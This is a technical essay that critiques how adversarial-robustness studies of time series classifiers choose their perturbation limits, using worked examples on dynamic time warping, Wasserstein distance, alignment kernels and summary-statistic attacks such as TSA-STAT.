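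The WISDM comparison has the same problem with units. An l2 change of 2, spread evenly over 600 numbers, alters each by about 0.08, while a change of 2 to every number has an l2 length of about 49. The 70% figure could also mean either that over 70% of the signals each need an ε of at least 2, or that the attacks reach a 70% success rate only once ε is that large. In the second case, a much smaller change may be enough for many signals. Still, a differently labelled pair within an l2 distance of 2 is within the limit whether ε restricts the l2 length or the change to each number, so an ε of 2 cannot guarantee the label on WISDM.

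In response to these results, Belkhouja and Doppa proposed a remedy that constrains a signal's summary statistics, and Belkhouja and colleagues proposed one that measures closeness by dynamic time warping.

### How the closest pair can mislead

The separation depends on only two signals, so a single wrong label can determine it. One SVHN image appears twice in the training data, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, which makes the separation zero. Another image is plainly mislabelled as 1. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images before arriving at 0.094. They also set aside several duplicates and noisy images in Restricted ImageNet, including a picture labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Neither time series paper reports such a check. If the series in Chlorine Concentration are z-normalised, as most in the UCR archive are, each has an l2 length of about 12.9,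 and a distance of 0.3 is only about 2% of that. Pairs this close could be labelling errors, or the classes could really differ by so little.

The closest pair can also be correctly labelled but unusual. In an activity dataset, a person who is about to start walking may stand still for most of a recording labelled as walking. That recording would lie close to many examples of standing, even if ordinary walking lies far from all of them. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) defines a "separation function" that helps show whether such cases are rare or common. For two classes and a given distance, it is the smallest share of the data that one would have to remove to leave the classes that far apart. In SVHN, removing 0.004% of the training images is enough to reach a distance of 0.094. If reaching 0.6 in Chlorine Concentration took a similarly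 tiny share, a limit just under 0.3 would pass the test for nearly all its signals. If it meant removing a third of the data, many signals would lie too close to another class for that limit to be safe.

Scaling also changes the distances between signals. The signals (0, 0.01, 0, −0.01) and (0, −0.01, 0, 0.01) are about 0.03 apart in l2 distance, but 4 apart after z-normalisation, which rescales both to a standard deviation of one. The signals (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 10, 0, −10) are about 12.7 apart before z-normalisation and identical after it. If the classes were "gentle shaking" and "violent shaking", normalising would reduce their separation to zero. Belkhouja and colleagues point out that normalisation corrects differences of scale but not shifts or warping in time. Two recordings of the same movement that start at different moments can therefore remain farther apart than recordings of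 two different movements.

When a series has several channels, a single limit is also stricter for some than for others. A change of 0.5 could be negligible in a channel that ranges over hundreds and overwhelming in one that ranges between 0 and 1. For the CERN crystal, Fink and colleagues therefore scaled the limits to each channel's standard deviation. They allowed 0.10 standard deviations for fluctuations that both detectors share and 0.02 for noise in each detector separately. Under these limits, the attack failed on 79.4% of test recordings. When they applied a single limit of 0.12 directly to the normalised data, it appeared to fail on only 9.5%. Once they discarded the perturbed signals that broke the original limits or no longer fooled the full system, the failure rate rose to 76.7%. So limits of the same nominal size can permit very different changes, and a class separation measured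 in one set of units is of little use for judging a limit set in another.

### How studies choose the limit

Belkhouja and Doppa kept ε below 0.4 for the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, partly because the classes were close together and partly because larger changes harmed adversarial training. This cap is still too high for Chlorine Concentration, where some signals with different labels are within an l2 distance of 0.3 of each other. An l2 limit would have to be below 0.15 to keep the balls of allowed changes around those signals from overlapping.

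Several recent studies chose their limits for reasons other than the distance between classes. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, used an l-infinity limit of 0.1 on all 128 UCR datasets so that every model faced the same attack. Kroll notes that earlier studies differ in both limit and norm, which makes their results hard to compare. A uniform limit solves that problem but doesn't account for how far apart the classes are in each dataset. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) also used a step of 0.1 for the fast gradient sign method across the UCR archive. The stated reason was that the settings kept the attacks stealthy, but a stealthy change can still alter the true label.

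Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, limited the change at each step to 0.3 to 0.4 on three UCR datasets, including GunPoint, and reported no comparison with the distance between classes. GunPoint traces have 150 steps, so moving every step by 0.3 gives an l2 change of about 3.7, or 30% of the l2 norm of a z-normalised trace. That may or may not be enough to turn a gun trace into a pointing trace.

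Fink and colleagues based their limits on the noise they observed in normal detector readings. This is a sound alternative to the separation test if the recorded event determines the true label, but not if an expert determines it by judging the altered trace.

### What a full report would contain

A useful report would first state the norm, the units and whether the experimenter measured distances before or after normalisation. It would then give the whole distribution of distances from each signal to its nearest neighbour with a different label, as Yang and colleagues do with histograms. The fifth percentile and the median would show whether close pairs are common, and the same distances under random labels would show how much of the distance comes from sparse data. It would also list any signals removed as duplicates or errors.

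Distances within each class also matter. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that even when classes are well separated, a signal can be closer to another class than to the rest of its own. For example, an unusual walking trace might be 3 away from the nearest running trace but 5 away from the nearest other walking trace. A limit of 1 passes the separation test, but the dataset has no nearby walking trace to support the claim that everything within 1 of this signal is still walking. The paper therefore reports how tightly each class clusters and how often a signal's nearest neighbour has the correct label.

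The distance between classes does not determine how well a classifier resists attacks, so the classifier still needs to be tested. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared three versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes, 7.12, but accuracy under attack differed, at 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%.

Finally, the report would compare each perturbation with the distances for the same signal. Suppose an attack succeeds on 200 signals, changing 120 of them by less than half the distance to their nearest differently labelled neighbour, 50 by between half and the full distance, and 30 by more than the full distance. An expert with limited time should start with those 30, because the distances give the least assurance that they kept their label. The expert should also examine a sample of the 120, because the true class boundary may be much closer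 than the nearest recorded signal with a different label.

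## Does closeness under time warping keep a signal in its class?

Dau and colleagues note that a walker's gait cycle naturally varies in duration by 10% or more, and this variation registers as a large change under a point-by-point distance. Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two signals in time before comparing them. Belkhouja and colleagues based an attack, DTW-AR, on it and argued that a perturbed signal is more likely to keep its true label if it stays close to the original under DTW. That is plausible when the classes do not depend on timing, but when they do, two signals can have a DTW distance of zero and still belong to different classes.

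### How to compute DTW

Take X = (0, 2, 0, 0) and Z = (0, 0, 3, 0). Both have a single peak, but Z's peak is slightly higher and comes one step later. Their squared Euclidean distance is 0 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 13. To find the DTW distance, we fill in a table C with the rule

C(i, j) = d(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}.

Here d measures the difference between two matched values, in this case as the squared difference. Each cell's value is d plus the smallest value among the cells above, to the left and diagonally above left.

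| | Z₁ = 0 | Z₂ = 0 | Z₃ = 3 | Z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 0** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **X₂ = 2** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **X₃ = 0** | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| **X₄ = 0** | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

For example, the squared difference between the two peaks is (2 − 3)² = 1, and the smallest value in a neighbouring cell is 0, so the cell for the peaks contains 1 + 0 = 1. The bottom right cell gives the DTW distance, which is also 1. (Some papers take the square root of this total.) The cells that lead to it form the alignment path, which here matches X₁ with Z₁ and Z₂, X₂ with Z₃, and both X₃ and X₄ with Z₄. A path must begin at the first step of both signals, end at the last, and never skip a step or go backwards. The diagonal path matches each step with its counterpart, and its total is 13, the squared Euclidean distance.

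*Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (2019) describes the same calculation as a search over "expansions", versions of a signal with some values repeated. Here X expands to (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and Z to (0, 0, 3, 0, 0), which differ only in the height of the peak. The DTW distance therefore includes the extra height but not the delay.

### The DTW-AR attack

DTW-AR is a targeted attack that uses gradient descent to minimise the sum of two losses. The first resembles the term f in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which falls as the wanted class gains on the others. It stops falling at −5, so the attack no longer pushes for misclassification once the wanted class leads by 5 logits. The second loss is meant to keep the perturbed signal X′ similar to the original:

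α₁ · dist_P(X, X′) − α₂ · dist_diag(X, X′).

The first term contains the distance between the two signals along an alignment path P, and the second contains their distance along the diagonal. The attack draws P at random before it starts and never changes it, which saves a great deal of computation. For example, recordings in Heartbeat, one of the test datasets, have 405 time steps, so a full DTW table has 164,025 cells, while a single path visits at most 809. The DTW distance is the smallest distance along any path, so if the distance along P is at most δ, the DTW distance is too.

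The choice of path determines how the attack distorts the signal. Along the path from the table above, the unaltered signal (0, 2, 0, 0) is at a distance of 8 from itself, because the path matches each peak with a neighbouring zero. The delayed signal (0, 0, 2, 0) is at a distance of 0 from the original. The second loss therefore pushes the attack towards a delayed copy, while the first pushes it towards misclassification. DTW-AR produces many different examples from one signal by using different paths.

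Belkhouja and colleagues also state a theorem that the cost along P equals the DTW distance once the attack has minimised it. On the heartbeat dataset ECG200, they found that the lowest-cost path converged to the random one. But the equality does not always hold. Let X be (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), and let P match its first three steps with the first step of X′. The cost along P is lowest when X′ starts at 2/3 and is zero afterwards, which gives about 2.67. Matching the third step of X with the second step of X′ instead lowers the cost to about 2.22. This gap is harmless because it only means that X′ is closer to X under DTW than the cost along P suggests.

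More seriously, the minus sign in the second loss can cancel the penalty for a large spike. The sign rewards Euclidean distance from the original, so that the attack finds examples that Euclidean attacks would miss. Belkhouja and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in their attack experiments. Suppose the matching cost is the absolute difference, and the path matches one step of X′ only with a peak of 2 in the original, while the diagonal matches it with a 0. If that step has the value 2, it contributes 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1 to the loss. If it has the value 10, it contributes 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −1 again, so the loss does not discourage a spike five times as high as the original peak. The published algorithm also has no step that enforces δ, and it picks its final output by the same loss. An experimenter who wants a DTW limit has to measure the distance afterwards.

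Belkhouja and colleagues exclude random paths that run close to the top right or bottom left corner of the table. Such a path matches a few steps of one signal with most of the other, so it could stretch a single peak across nearly the whole recording. They plotted the output of one and judged by eye that it no longer resembled the original. But a signal made with a corner path can be just as close under DTW as one made with a central path, so by excluding corner paths they accept that a small DTW distance does not guarantee similarity.

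### A larger search space

The main theorem in support of DTW-AR compares two regions around a signal X. One contains every signal whose squared Euclidean distance from X is at most δ, and the other contains every signal whose DTW distance from X is at most δ. Belkhouja and colleagues proved that the DTW region contains the whole Euclidean region and more besides. The proof is short: the squared Euclidean distance is the cost of the diagonal path, and DTW takes the cheapest path of all, so it can never be larger. (If X is completely flat the two regions are identical, because every step of X′ must then match the same value.)

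This shows that a DTW attack can reach signals that a Euclidean attack with the same limit cannot, but it does not show that those signals keep their labels. In the earlier machine example, raising the peak from 0.90 to 1.05 creates a real fault. The squared Euclidean distance and the DTW distance are both 0.0225, because warping cannot offset a change in height. Every change of class that a Euclidean limit allows is also possible under the same DTW limit.

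The theorem therefore conflicts with another of the paper's arguments. Belkhouja and colleagues drew a diagram of two classes in which a signal's Euclidean neighbourhood reaches into the other class but its DTW neighbourhood does not. This cannot happen when both neighbourhoods use the same data and the same distance limit.

The DTW and Euclidean limits need not be the same. Delaying the peak in (0, 2, 0, 0) by one step gives a squared Euclidean distance of 8 but a DTW distance of 0. A DTW limit of 0.01 would allow the delay and still forbid the rise from 0.90 to 1.05, whereas a Euclidean limit loose enough for the delay would allow both. This is an advantage for DTW if delays do not change a signal's class. The theorem does not address this advantage, which depends on whether DTW shrinks distances within a class more than distances between classes. DTW never increases either kind of distance,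 so the pairs in WISDM that have different labels and lie within an l2 distance of 2 are at most 4 apart under DTW with squared costs.

### Different signals at distance zero

DTW differs from ordinary distances in two ways that matter for true labels. Two different signals can be at distance zero, and the distance between two signals can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third (Jain, 2018, *Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance*).

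Imagine a sensor on a valve that reads 1 while the valve is open. Three recordings look like this:

- A = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0): the valve never opens.
- B = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0): the valve opens briefly.
- C = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0): the valve stays open for three steps.

The DTW distance between B and C is 0, because a path can match the single 1 in B with all three 1s in C. If a brief opening is normal and a longer one means the valve is sticking, B and C have different true labels. No DTW limit, however small, can separate them, but an l2 limit below √2 (about 1.41) would do so.

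The flat signal A shows the second problem, which is that DTW breaks the triangle inequality on which the separation test depends. The DTW distance is 1 from A to B and 0 from B to C, but 3 from A to C, which is more than the other two combined. Suppose a dataset contains only A and C, with different labels. Their separation is 3, so a limit of 1 is below half of it, and under a norm the regions within that limit of each signal could not overlap. Under DTW, both regions contain B, so adversarial training could give B two different labels, which a limit below half the separation is supposed to prevent.

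A class can also depend on when something happens. To illustrate this, Dau, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing dynamic time warping's window width for time series data mining applications*, made an artificial dataset modelled on real ones such as yearly records of snow melt. Each signal is 500 random numbers with a high plateau, 5 to 20 steps long, added at some point. It belongs to class A if the plateau is in the first half and to class B if it is between steps 300 and 500. They grouped ten of the signals by similarity. With unlimited warping the groups looked random, because DTW can match an early plateau with a late one. Euclidean distance did no better, because plateaus of the same class rarely overlap exactly. Limiting warping to 10% of the signal's length separated the two classes correctly.

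Belkhouja and colleagues allow for this in principle. They write that adversarial examples depend on the task, because the task defines "the notion of invariance we care about". They use DTW partly because it gives a small distance when the Doppler effect changes a signal's frequency. That suits a classifier that recognises ambulance sirens, but it would not suit one that detects whether the ambulance is approaching or moving away, because the change in frequency is then the evidence for the class.

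### Do real classes cluster better under DTW?

The paper's visual evidence comes from multidimensional scaling, which plots each signal as a point in two dimensions so that the distances between points match the distances between signals as closely as possible. In the plots of Synthetic Control, a UCR dataset of simulated signals in six classes, signals of the same class form tighter groups with less overlap under DTW than under Euclidean distance. Belkhouja and colleagues also plotted Synthetic Control and another dataset, Plane, under the l1 and l-infinity norms, and found the classes mixed together much as under Euclidean distance. They concluded that an adversarial example is more likely to stay among its own class when distance is measured with DTW.

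Such a plot can show that recorded signals of one class lie closer to each other than to other classes. It contains no perturbed signals, so it cannot show where they belong. It is also only approximate. For DTW it has to be, because an exact plot of the three valve recordings would put B and C at the same point but at different distances from A.

The answer also depends on the choice of datasets. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test signal the label of the closest training signal, so its accuracy measures how often the two signals share a class. The documentation of pyts, a Python library for time series classification, lists this accuracy for several distances.

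| Dataset | Euclidean | DTW | DTW with a fitted limit on warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Control | 88.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Plane | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GunPoint | 91.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| ECG200 | 88.0% | 77.0% | 88.0% |

The plots show Synthetic Control and Plane, the two datasets in this table that suit DTW best. On ECG200, unlimited warping nearly doubles the error rate, from 12% to 23%, so a plot of ECG200 might well have favoured Euclidean distance. *Uncertainty-DTW for Time Series and Sequences* (2022) reports an average accuracy across the UCR archive of 74.2% for DTW and 71.2% for Euclidean distance. DTW's advantage is modest and varies greatly between datasets.

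Belkhouja and colleagues report much weaker results for multivariate data. Their nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW scored 56% on Epilepsy and 63% on Heartbeat, while their convolutional network scored 95% and 70%. They used these figures to argue that neural networks are worth studying because simpler methods perform badly. But the figures also count against their choice of DTW as a distance. On Epilepsy, the closest signal under DTW had the wrong label 44% of the time, so closeness under DTW is poor evidence that a perturbed signal has kept its class.

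The Epilepsy figure of 56% is probably wrong, however, and the better evidence on this dataset supports DTW. Healthy volunteers wore a wrist sensor while they walked, ran, sawed or imitated a seizure. Bagnall and colleagues, who published the dataset in the UEA archive, report 96% to 98% accuracy for nearest-neighbour classifiers with DTW and 67% with Euclidean distance. Three of the volunteers supplied the training signals and the other three the test signals, so DTW worked even across people. Belkhouja and colleagues used a version of DTW with a warping limit of 10, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because their 56% is below even the archive's Euclidean score.

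Heartbeat supports neither side. It contains 113 normal and 296 abnormal heart recordings, so a classifier that always predicts "abnormal" would be correct about 72% of the time. The network scored below that, at 70%, and Bagnall and colleagues did no better with DTW, scoring 66% to 72%. Eight newer classifiers that Middlehurst and colleagues tested scored between 74% and 78%.

High nearest-neighbour accuracy shows that natural recordings of different activities rarely resemble each other after warping, but it leaves open whether an adversarial signal keeps its label. An attack can distort a signal in ways that no volunteer's movement would, so the nearest recorded signal may not indicate the correct label.

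### Limiting how far a signal can warp

Researchers usually prevent excessive warping with a window, which forbids matches between steps that are too far apart in time. They give its width w as a percentage of the signal's length. At 0% each step can match only its counterpart, which gives the Euclidean distance, and at 100% there is no restriction. Dau and colleagues write that few problems need a window wider than 20%.

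For each UCR dataset, the archivists fit w to the training signals. For every width, they classify each signal by its nearest neighbour among the rest, then choose the smallest w with the lowest error. On the 128 datasets, DTW with a fitted window beat Euclidean distance on most problems, although Dau and colleagues call this "almost tautological" because w can always be set to 0%, which is the same as using Euclidean distance. In the table above, the fitted window restores ECG200 to 88%. The method is less reliable when there are few training signals. On GunPoint, which has 50, the fitted window is 0%, but a window of 2% would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 2.7%.

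A window reduces the valve problem but doesn't remove it. If steps can match only when they are at most r steps apart, a pulse one step long can widen to at most 2r + 1 steps without adding to the distance. Setting r = 1 still allows the change from B to C. An engineer who knew a sticking valve stays open for at least 20 steps could set r as high as 9 and be sure that a one-step opening can't widen into a fault without adding to the distance.

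Fitting w by nearest-neighbour accuracy does not provide that kind of assurance. Dau and colleagues found that the best width for classification often differs from the best width for clustering, which groups signals without using labels. On the Swedish Leaf dataset, allowing some warping slightly improves classification, but at a width of 10% cluster quality falls from 0.87 to 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one close signal with the correct label, so it can succeed even when other classes are nearby. An attacker can use any signal within the limit, which makes clustering the more relevant test. Dau and colleagues also found that the best width changes with the number of signals in the dataset. Collecting more data does not move the true boundary between two classes, so the fitted width cannot measure how far a signal can be warped before its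 true label changes.

### Counting every alignment

DTW compares two signals using only their best alignment. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) uses the global alignment kernel (GAK), which takes all alignments into account. The kernel k is the sum of exp(−d_π/ν) over every alignment π, where d_π is the total mismatch between the points that π pairs, and the corresponding distance is −ν log k. Alignments with low mismatch contribute most to the sum, and the constant ν sets how quickly the contribution shrinks as mismatch grows. Two signals therefore count as similar when many alignments between them have low mismatch.

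This makes the kernel a little more sensitive to the width of a pulse. With ν = 1 and absolute differences as costs, the distance from the brief valve opening B to itself is about −5.6, and the distance from B to the longer opening C is about −4.4. Both values are negative because the sum contains many alignments. DTW gives 0 for both pairs. The difference disappears as ν approaches zero, because the kernel distance then approaches the DTW distance.

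Belkhouja and colleagues proved that the kernel distance is never larger than the DTW distance, and is smaller by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of alignments. The signals within a given kernel distance of the original therefore include all those within the same DTW distance, which in turn include all those within the same Euclidean distance. Any change of class that is possible under DTW or Euclidean distance is still possible under the kernel distance.

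Their method, RO-TS, is a form of adversarial training that penalises the kernel distance of perturbations instead of setting a fixed limit on it. To save time, it samples 15% of the alignments. Belkhouja and colleagues compared its accuracy under attacks and random noise with that of the same method using Euclidean distance. The kernel version did significantly better on three datasets, ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports. On others, including Synthetic Control, the two performed about equally, even though the plots had shown Synthetic Control's classes separating much better under DTW. In all these tests, the perturbed signals were scored against their original labels, so the results cannot show whether those labels were still correct.

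### Moving a signal's values along the time axis

The Wasserstein distance treats a signal as an amount of material at each time step and measures how much work it takes to rearrange one signal into another. For univariate signals, it is the absolute difference between the two signals' running totals, summed over all time steps. Delaying the valve's brief opening by one step gives a distance of 1, and delaying it by two steps gives 2, whereas DTW gives 0 for both. The Wasserstein distance therefore tolerates small shifts in time but grows as the shifts get larger. It also detects widening. If B and C each have a total of 1, the distance between them is 2/3.

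The Wasserstein distance is much less sensitive to fast oscillation than to a constant lift. For the four-step signal from the start, the jitter (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) gives a distance of 0.2, while a constant lift of 0.1 gives 1.0. The gap grows with length, and over 100 steps the jitter gives 5 and the lift 505. Chen and colleagues' smoothness measure ranks the two the other way round and gives the lift zero. If vibration indicates a machine fault, a small Wasserstein distance is weak evidence that a signal has kept its label. Treating the distance as the work of moving material also requires that the signals have no negative values and that their totals are equal. Z-normalised signals have negative values, so the formula still gives a number for them, but it no longer measures that work.

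Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, used this distance in a version of projected gradient descent. After each step, their attack clips the signal to an l-infinity limit and then moves it back within the Wasserstein limit. They added the clipping partly because the Wasserstein limit alone was not enough. In one comparison, two perturbed heartbeats were both 0.99 from the original, but the clipped one looked clearly more similar to it. The clipping, like the corner paths in DTW-AR, is a second restriction used alongside the distance, and the researchers justified it by how the signals looked.

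The attack changed up to 100% of predictions on ECG5000, 74% on ECGFiveDays and 62% on ECG200. Wang and colleagues explain the ECG5000 result with a plot in which the classes overlap, which makes predictions easier to change. But overlap also makes it more likely that a perturbed heartbeat really belongs to its new class, so some of the changed predictions may be correct. The two classes in ECGFiveDays are dates on which the same 67-year-old man had his heart recorded, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge by eye which date an altered heartbeat belongs to. Wang and colleagues compared the plots themselves, without asking cardiologists to label the examples, and concluded that their examples looked more natural than those of the standard attack.

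### Guarantees under DTW

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gave the first guarantee that a decision stays the same for every signal within a given DTW distance of the original. It applies to anomaly detectors, which decide only whether a signal is normal or abnormal. The method adds random noise to the signal many times and uses a percentile of the resulting anomaly scores. An existing mathematical result then guarantees, with high probability, that the decision stays the same for any change to the signal up to some l2 length r.

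Liu and colleagues convert r into a DTW radius using an envelope around the signal, which runs at each time step from the lowest to the highest value the signal takes within the warping window. DTW may treat signals inside the envelope as identical to the original, so the l2 guarantee has to cover all of them before any guarantee holds under DTW. Let R be the l2 distance from the signal to the farthest point of the envelope. For the brief valve opening B with a window of one step, the envelope runs from 0 to 1 at the second, third and fourth steps, so R is √3, or about 1.73. If r is no larger than that, the DTW radius is zero.

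When r is larger than R, the published formula appears to give too large a DTW radius. The formula is √(M² + r² − R²) − M, where M is the largest deviation that the envelope allows at any single step. Take the rising signal (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8), a window of one step and r = 5.3. The formula gives a radius of about 3.59. The signal (3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9) is at a DTW distance of about 3.46 (taking the square root, as Liu and colleagues do), so the guarantee should cover it. But its l2 distance is about 5.39, which is outside the region covered by the noise method's guarantee. The simpler radius r − R, here about 2.47, avoids the problem because a signal within that DTW distance of the original is at most r − R from the envelope, and every signal in the envelope is within R of the original.

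Liu and colleagues improved detection under DTW-based attacks by up to 18.7% in F1 score, compared with a detector certified only for l2 changes. These gains are useful if the warped signals have kept their true labels, but otherwise the guarantee can certify a wrong decision. A detector certified for any positive DTW radius around the brief opening B must make the same decision about the longer opening C, because the DTW distance between them is zero. If C is the fault the detector is meant to find, the detector will miss it. A certified digit classifier tested by Tramèr and colleagues failed in the same way, keeping its answer after the image had changed enough for people to see a different digit.

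## Do matching summary statistics keep a signal in its class?

DTW gives a distance of zero between a valve's brief opening, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and a longer one, (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), even though their means are 0.17 and 0.5. In their attack, TSA-STAT, Belkhouja and Doppa treat a perturbed signal as similar to the original if a few summary statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, hardly change. Small delays have little effect on these statistics, while changes in level or spread still show up in them. But the statistics don't depend on the order of the measurements, so a rising signal and a falling one can match exactly.

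### How TSA-STAT works

The attack replaces the norm bound in the standard definition with a separate bound for each statistic Sᵢ:

|Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)| ≤ εᵢ for every i, and F(X′) ≠ F(X).

If a signal has several channels, each channel has its own mean, standard deviation and so on, and the largest difference across the channels has to stay within εᵢ.

To produce X′, the attack puts the original through a polynomial:

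X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X².

The powers apply to each measurement separately. Each coefficient is a table of the same size as X, so it can take a different value at every time step. Belkhouja and Doppa used polynomials of degree 1 and 2.

Gradient descent then adjusts the coefficients to minimise the sum of two losses. The classification loss is the term f from the Carlini-Wagner attack, but as in DTW-AR, it cannot fall below a fixed value, here −20. The statistical loss is the sum of the differences |Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)|. The table shows the statistical loss for four ways of altering the rising signal (0, 1, 2, 3), using the mean, standard deviation (SD), root mean square (RMS, the square root of the average squared measurement) and skewness (how lopsided the values are around their mean).

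| Alteration | Polynomial | Perturbed signal | Mean | SD | RMS | Skewness | Statistical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.2 + X | (0.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Stretch | 1.1X | (0, 1.1, 2.2, 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Bend | X + 0.1X² | (0, 1.1, 2.4, 3.9) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.34 |
| Reversal | 3 − X | (3, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

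The first three perturbed signals still rise. The fourth, the reversed signal, falls and has the lowest statistical loss. Suppose the target class is "falling" and the classifier gives the lifted signal logits of 4 for rising and 1 for falling. The classification loss is then 3, and the total loss is 3.36. If the classifier gives the reversed signal logits of 1 for rising and 4 for falling, the total loss is −3. Minimising the total loss therefore favours the reversed signal, which the classifier has labelled correctly because the signal does fall.

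The experiments also penalise changes in the statistics without strictly limiting them. Belkhouja and Doppa ran the attack until the loss fell below 0.1 or it had taken 5,000 steps. If that threshold applies to the combined loss, a signal with a classification loss of −5 and a statistical loss of 5 meets it. In their tests on WISDM the differences shrank to small values, but, as with DTW-AR, an experimenter has to check afterwards that they are within the limits. The loss has no term for the distance between X′ and X, and the coefficients start at random values, so only the statistics tie the result to the original.

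### Choosing the statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa began with nine candidate statistics: the mean, standard deviation, median, mode, interquartile range, skewness, kurtosis, root mean square and autocorrelation. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values, and autocorrelation measures how strongly each measurement resembles those shortly before it. On a subset of WISDM, they tested whether gradient descent could bring each statistic of the perturbed signal close to its target. They dropped the ones that converged poorly and repeated the test with larger combinations of up to four statistics. This left the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness or kurtosis.

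The test selects statistics that the attack can easily match. It does not measure whether a statistic is related to the classes. Autocorrelation, the only candidate that depends on the order of the measurements, failed the test. Belkhouja and Doppa justify the use of statistics partly by citing *Highly comparative feature-based time-series classification* (Fulcher and Jones, 2014). But Fulcher and Jones started from thousands of features, including many that describe correlation over time, and had their classifiers learn which ones distinguish the classes of each dataset.

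The root mean square is nearly redundant among the four statistics. The appendix to the TSA-STAT paper shows that its square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so an attack that holds those two exactly cannot change it. When the bounds are loose, however, it adds a constraint. Raising both the mean and the standard deviation of (0, 1, 2, 3) by 0.1 raises the root mean square by 0.14, so a bound of 0.1 on all three would forbid a change that the bounds on the mean and standard deviation alone would allow.

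The mean and standard deviation reveal more about the class in some datasets than in others. In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) trained a linear classifier on these two numbers alone and tested it on all 128 UCR datasets. It beat chance on 69. Adding 22 features that don't depend on the mean or standard deviation, many of which depend on the order of the values, raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points across the 124 datasets where they could compute these features. But on 45 of those datasets, the extra features made no statistically significant difference.

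TSA-STAT's constraint is most useful when the mean and standard deviation distinguish the classes, as they do in two datasets. In InsectEPGRegularTrain, each series records the voltage in a circuit that connects an insect to its food, and each class has its own typical mean voltage. In GunPointOldVersusYoung, the classes are two actors, and the younger one, who is shorter, produces traces with a lower mean and less variation. Henderson and colleagues classified both datasets perfectly from the two statistics. If an attack on either dataset keeps both statistics well inside the original class's range, that is evidence that the label has survived. The evidence depends on the equipment staying the same, though, because moving the camera would change both statistics without changing the actor.

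Most UCR datasets cannot provide such evidence because z-normalisation has removed it. According to *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024), the first 85 datasets in the archive come already z-normalised. These include the six univariate datasets in the TSA-STAT experiments. Their signals therefore all have the same mean, standard deviation and root mean square. Constraints on these three statistics still restrict the attacker, but any recorded signal from another class would satisfy them perfectly. Of the summary statistics, only skewness or kurtosis could still separate the classes.

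### Different classes with identical statistics

Reordering a signal's measurements leaves all of TSA-STAT's final statistics unchanged. For example, all 24 orderings of the signal (0, 1, 2, 3) have the same statistics. In several of the paper's datasets, the class depends on order, so matching statistics don't guarantee that a signal keeps its class.

Signals with the same summary statistics can belong to different classes. The clearest case is Synthetic Control, a dataset that simulates the charts engineers use to monitor a production process. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Synthetic Control Chart Time Series* (1999) lists its six classes as normal, cyclic, increasing trend, decreasing trend, upward shift and downward shift. Reversing an increasing trend in time produces a decreasing one with exactly the same statistics, and reversing an upward shift produces a downward shift.

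Euclidean distance separates rising from falling trends much better than summary statistics do. The UCI KDD Archive's *Synthetic Control Chart Time Series* (1999) warns that Euclidean distance often confuses three pairs of classes: normal with cyclic, increasing trend with upward shift, and decreasing trend with downward shift. It does not list rising and falling trends as a confused pair. The l2 distance between a z-normalised straight line and its reversal is 2√T, where T is the number of steps, and this is the maximum for two z-normalised signals of that length. For example, (0, 1, 2, 3) has a standard deviation of about 1.12, and after normalisation its distance from its reversal is 4, even though the two signals have matching summary statistics.

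In the version of TSA-STAT that uses kurtosis, turning a signal upside down around its mean also leaves every statistic unchanged. For example, the signal (0, 0, 2, 0) becomes (1, 1, −1, 1), so a peak turns into a dip. Skewness would change from 1.15 to −1.15, but kurtosis stays the same because it does not depend on the direction of a deviation. For z-normalised data, this alteration is the polynomial X′ = −X, so a single set of coefficients would turn every rising trend in Synthetic Control into a falling one at a statistical loss of zero. A classifier that then predicted "decreasing trend" would be right, but the experiment would count the prediction as a successful attack.

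The argument is even more precise for Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, another simulated dataset in the experiments. In the pyts documentation's formulas, each signal is one of three shapes plus random noise. A cylinder is a flat plateau, a bell ramps up from zero and then drops, and a funnel jumps up and then ramps down. An attacker who reverses only the ramp section of a bell gets a funnel with the same start, end and height. The noise is independent at each step, so reordering it does not change its distribution, and the altered signals follow exactly the distribution from which the simulation draws funnels. Any oracle that judges the trace would assign a different label, although the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis are the same.

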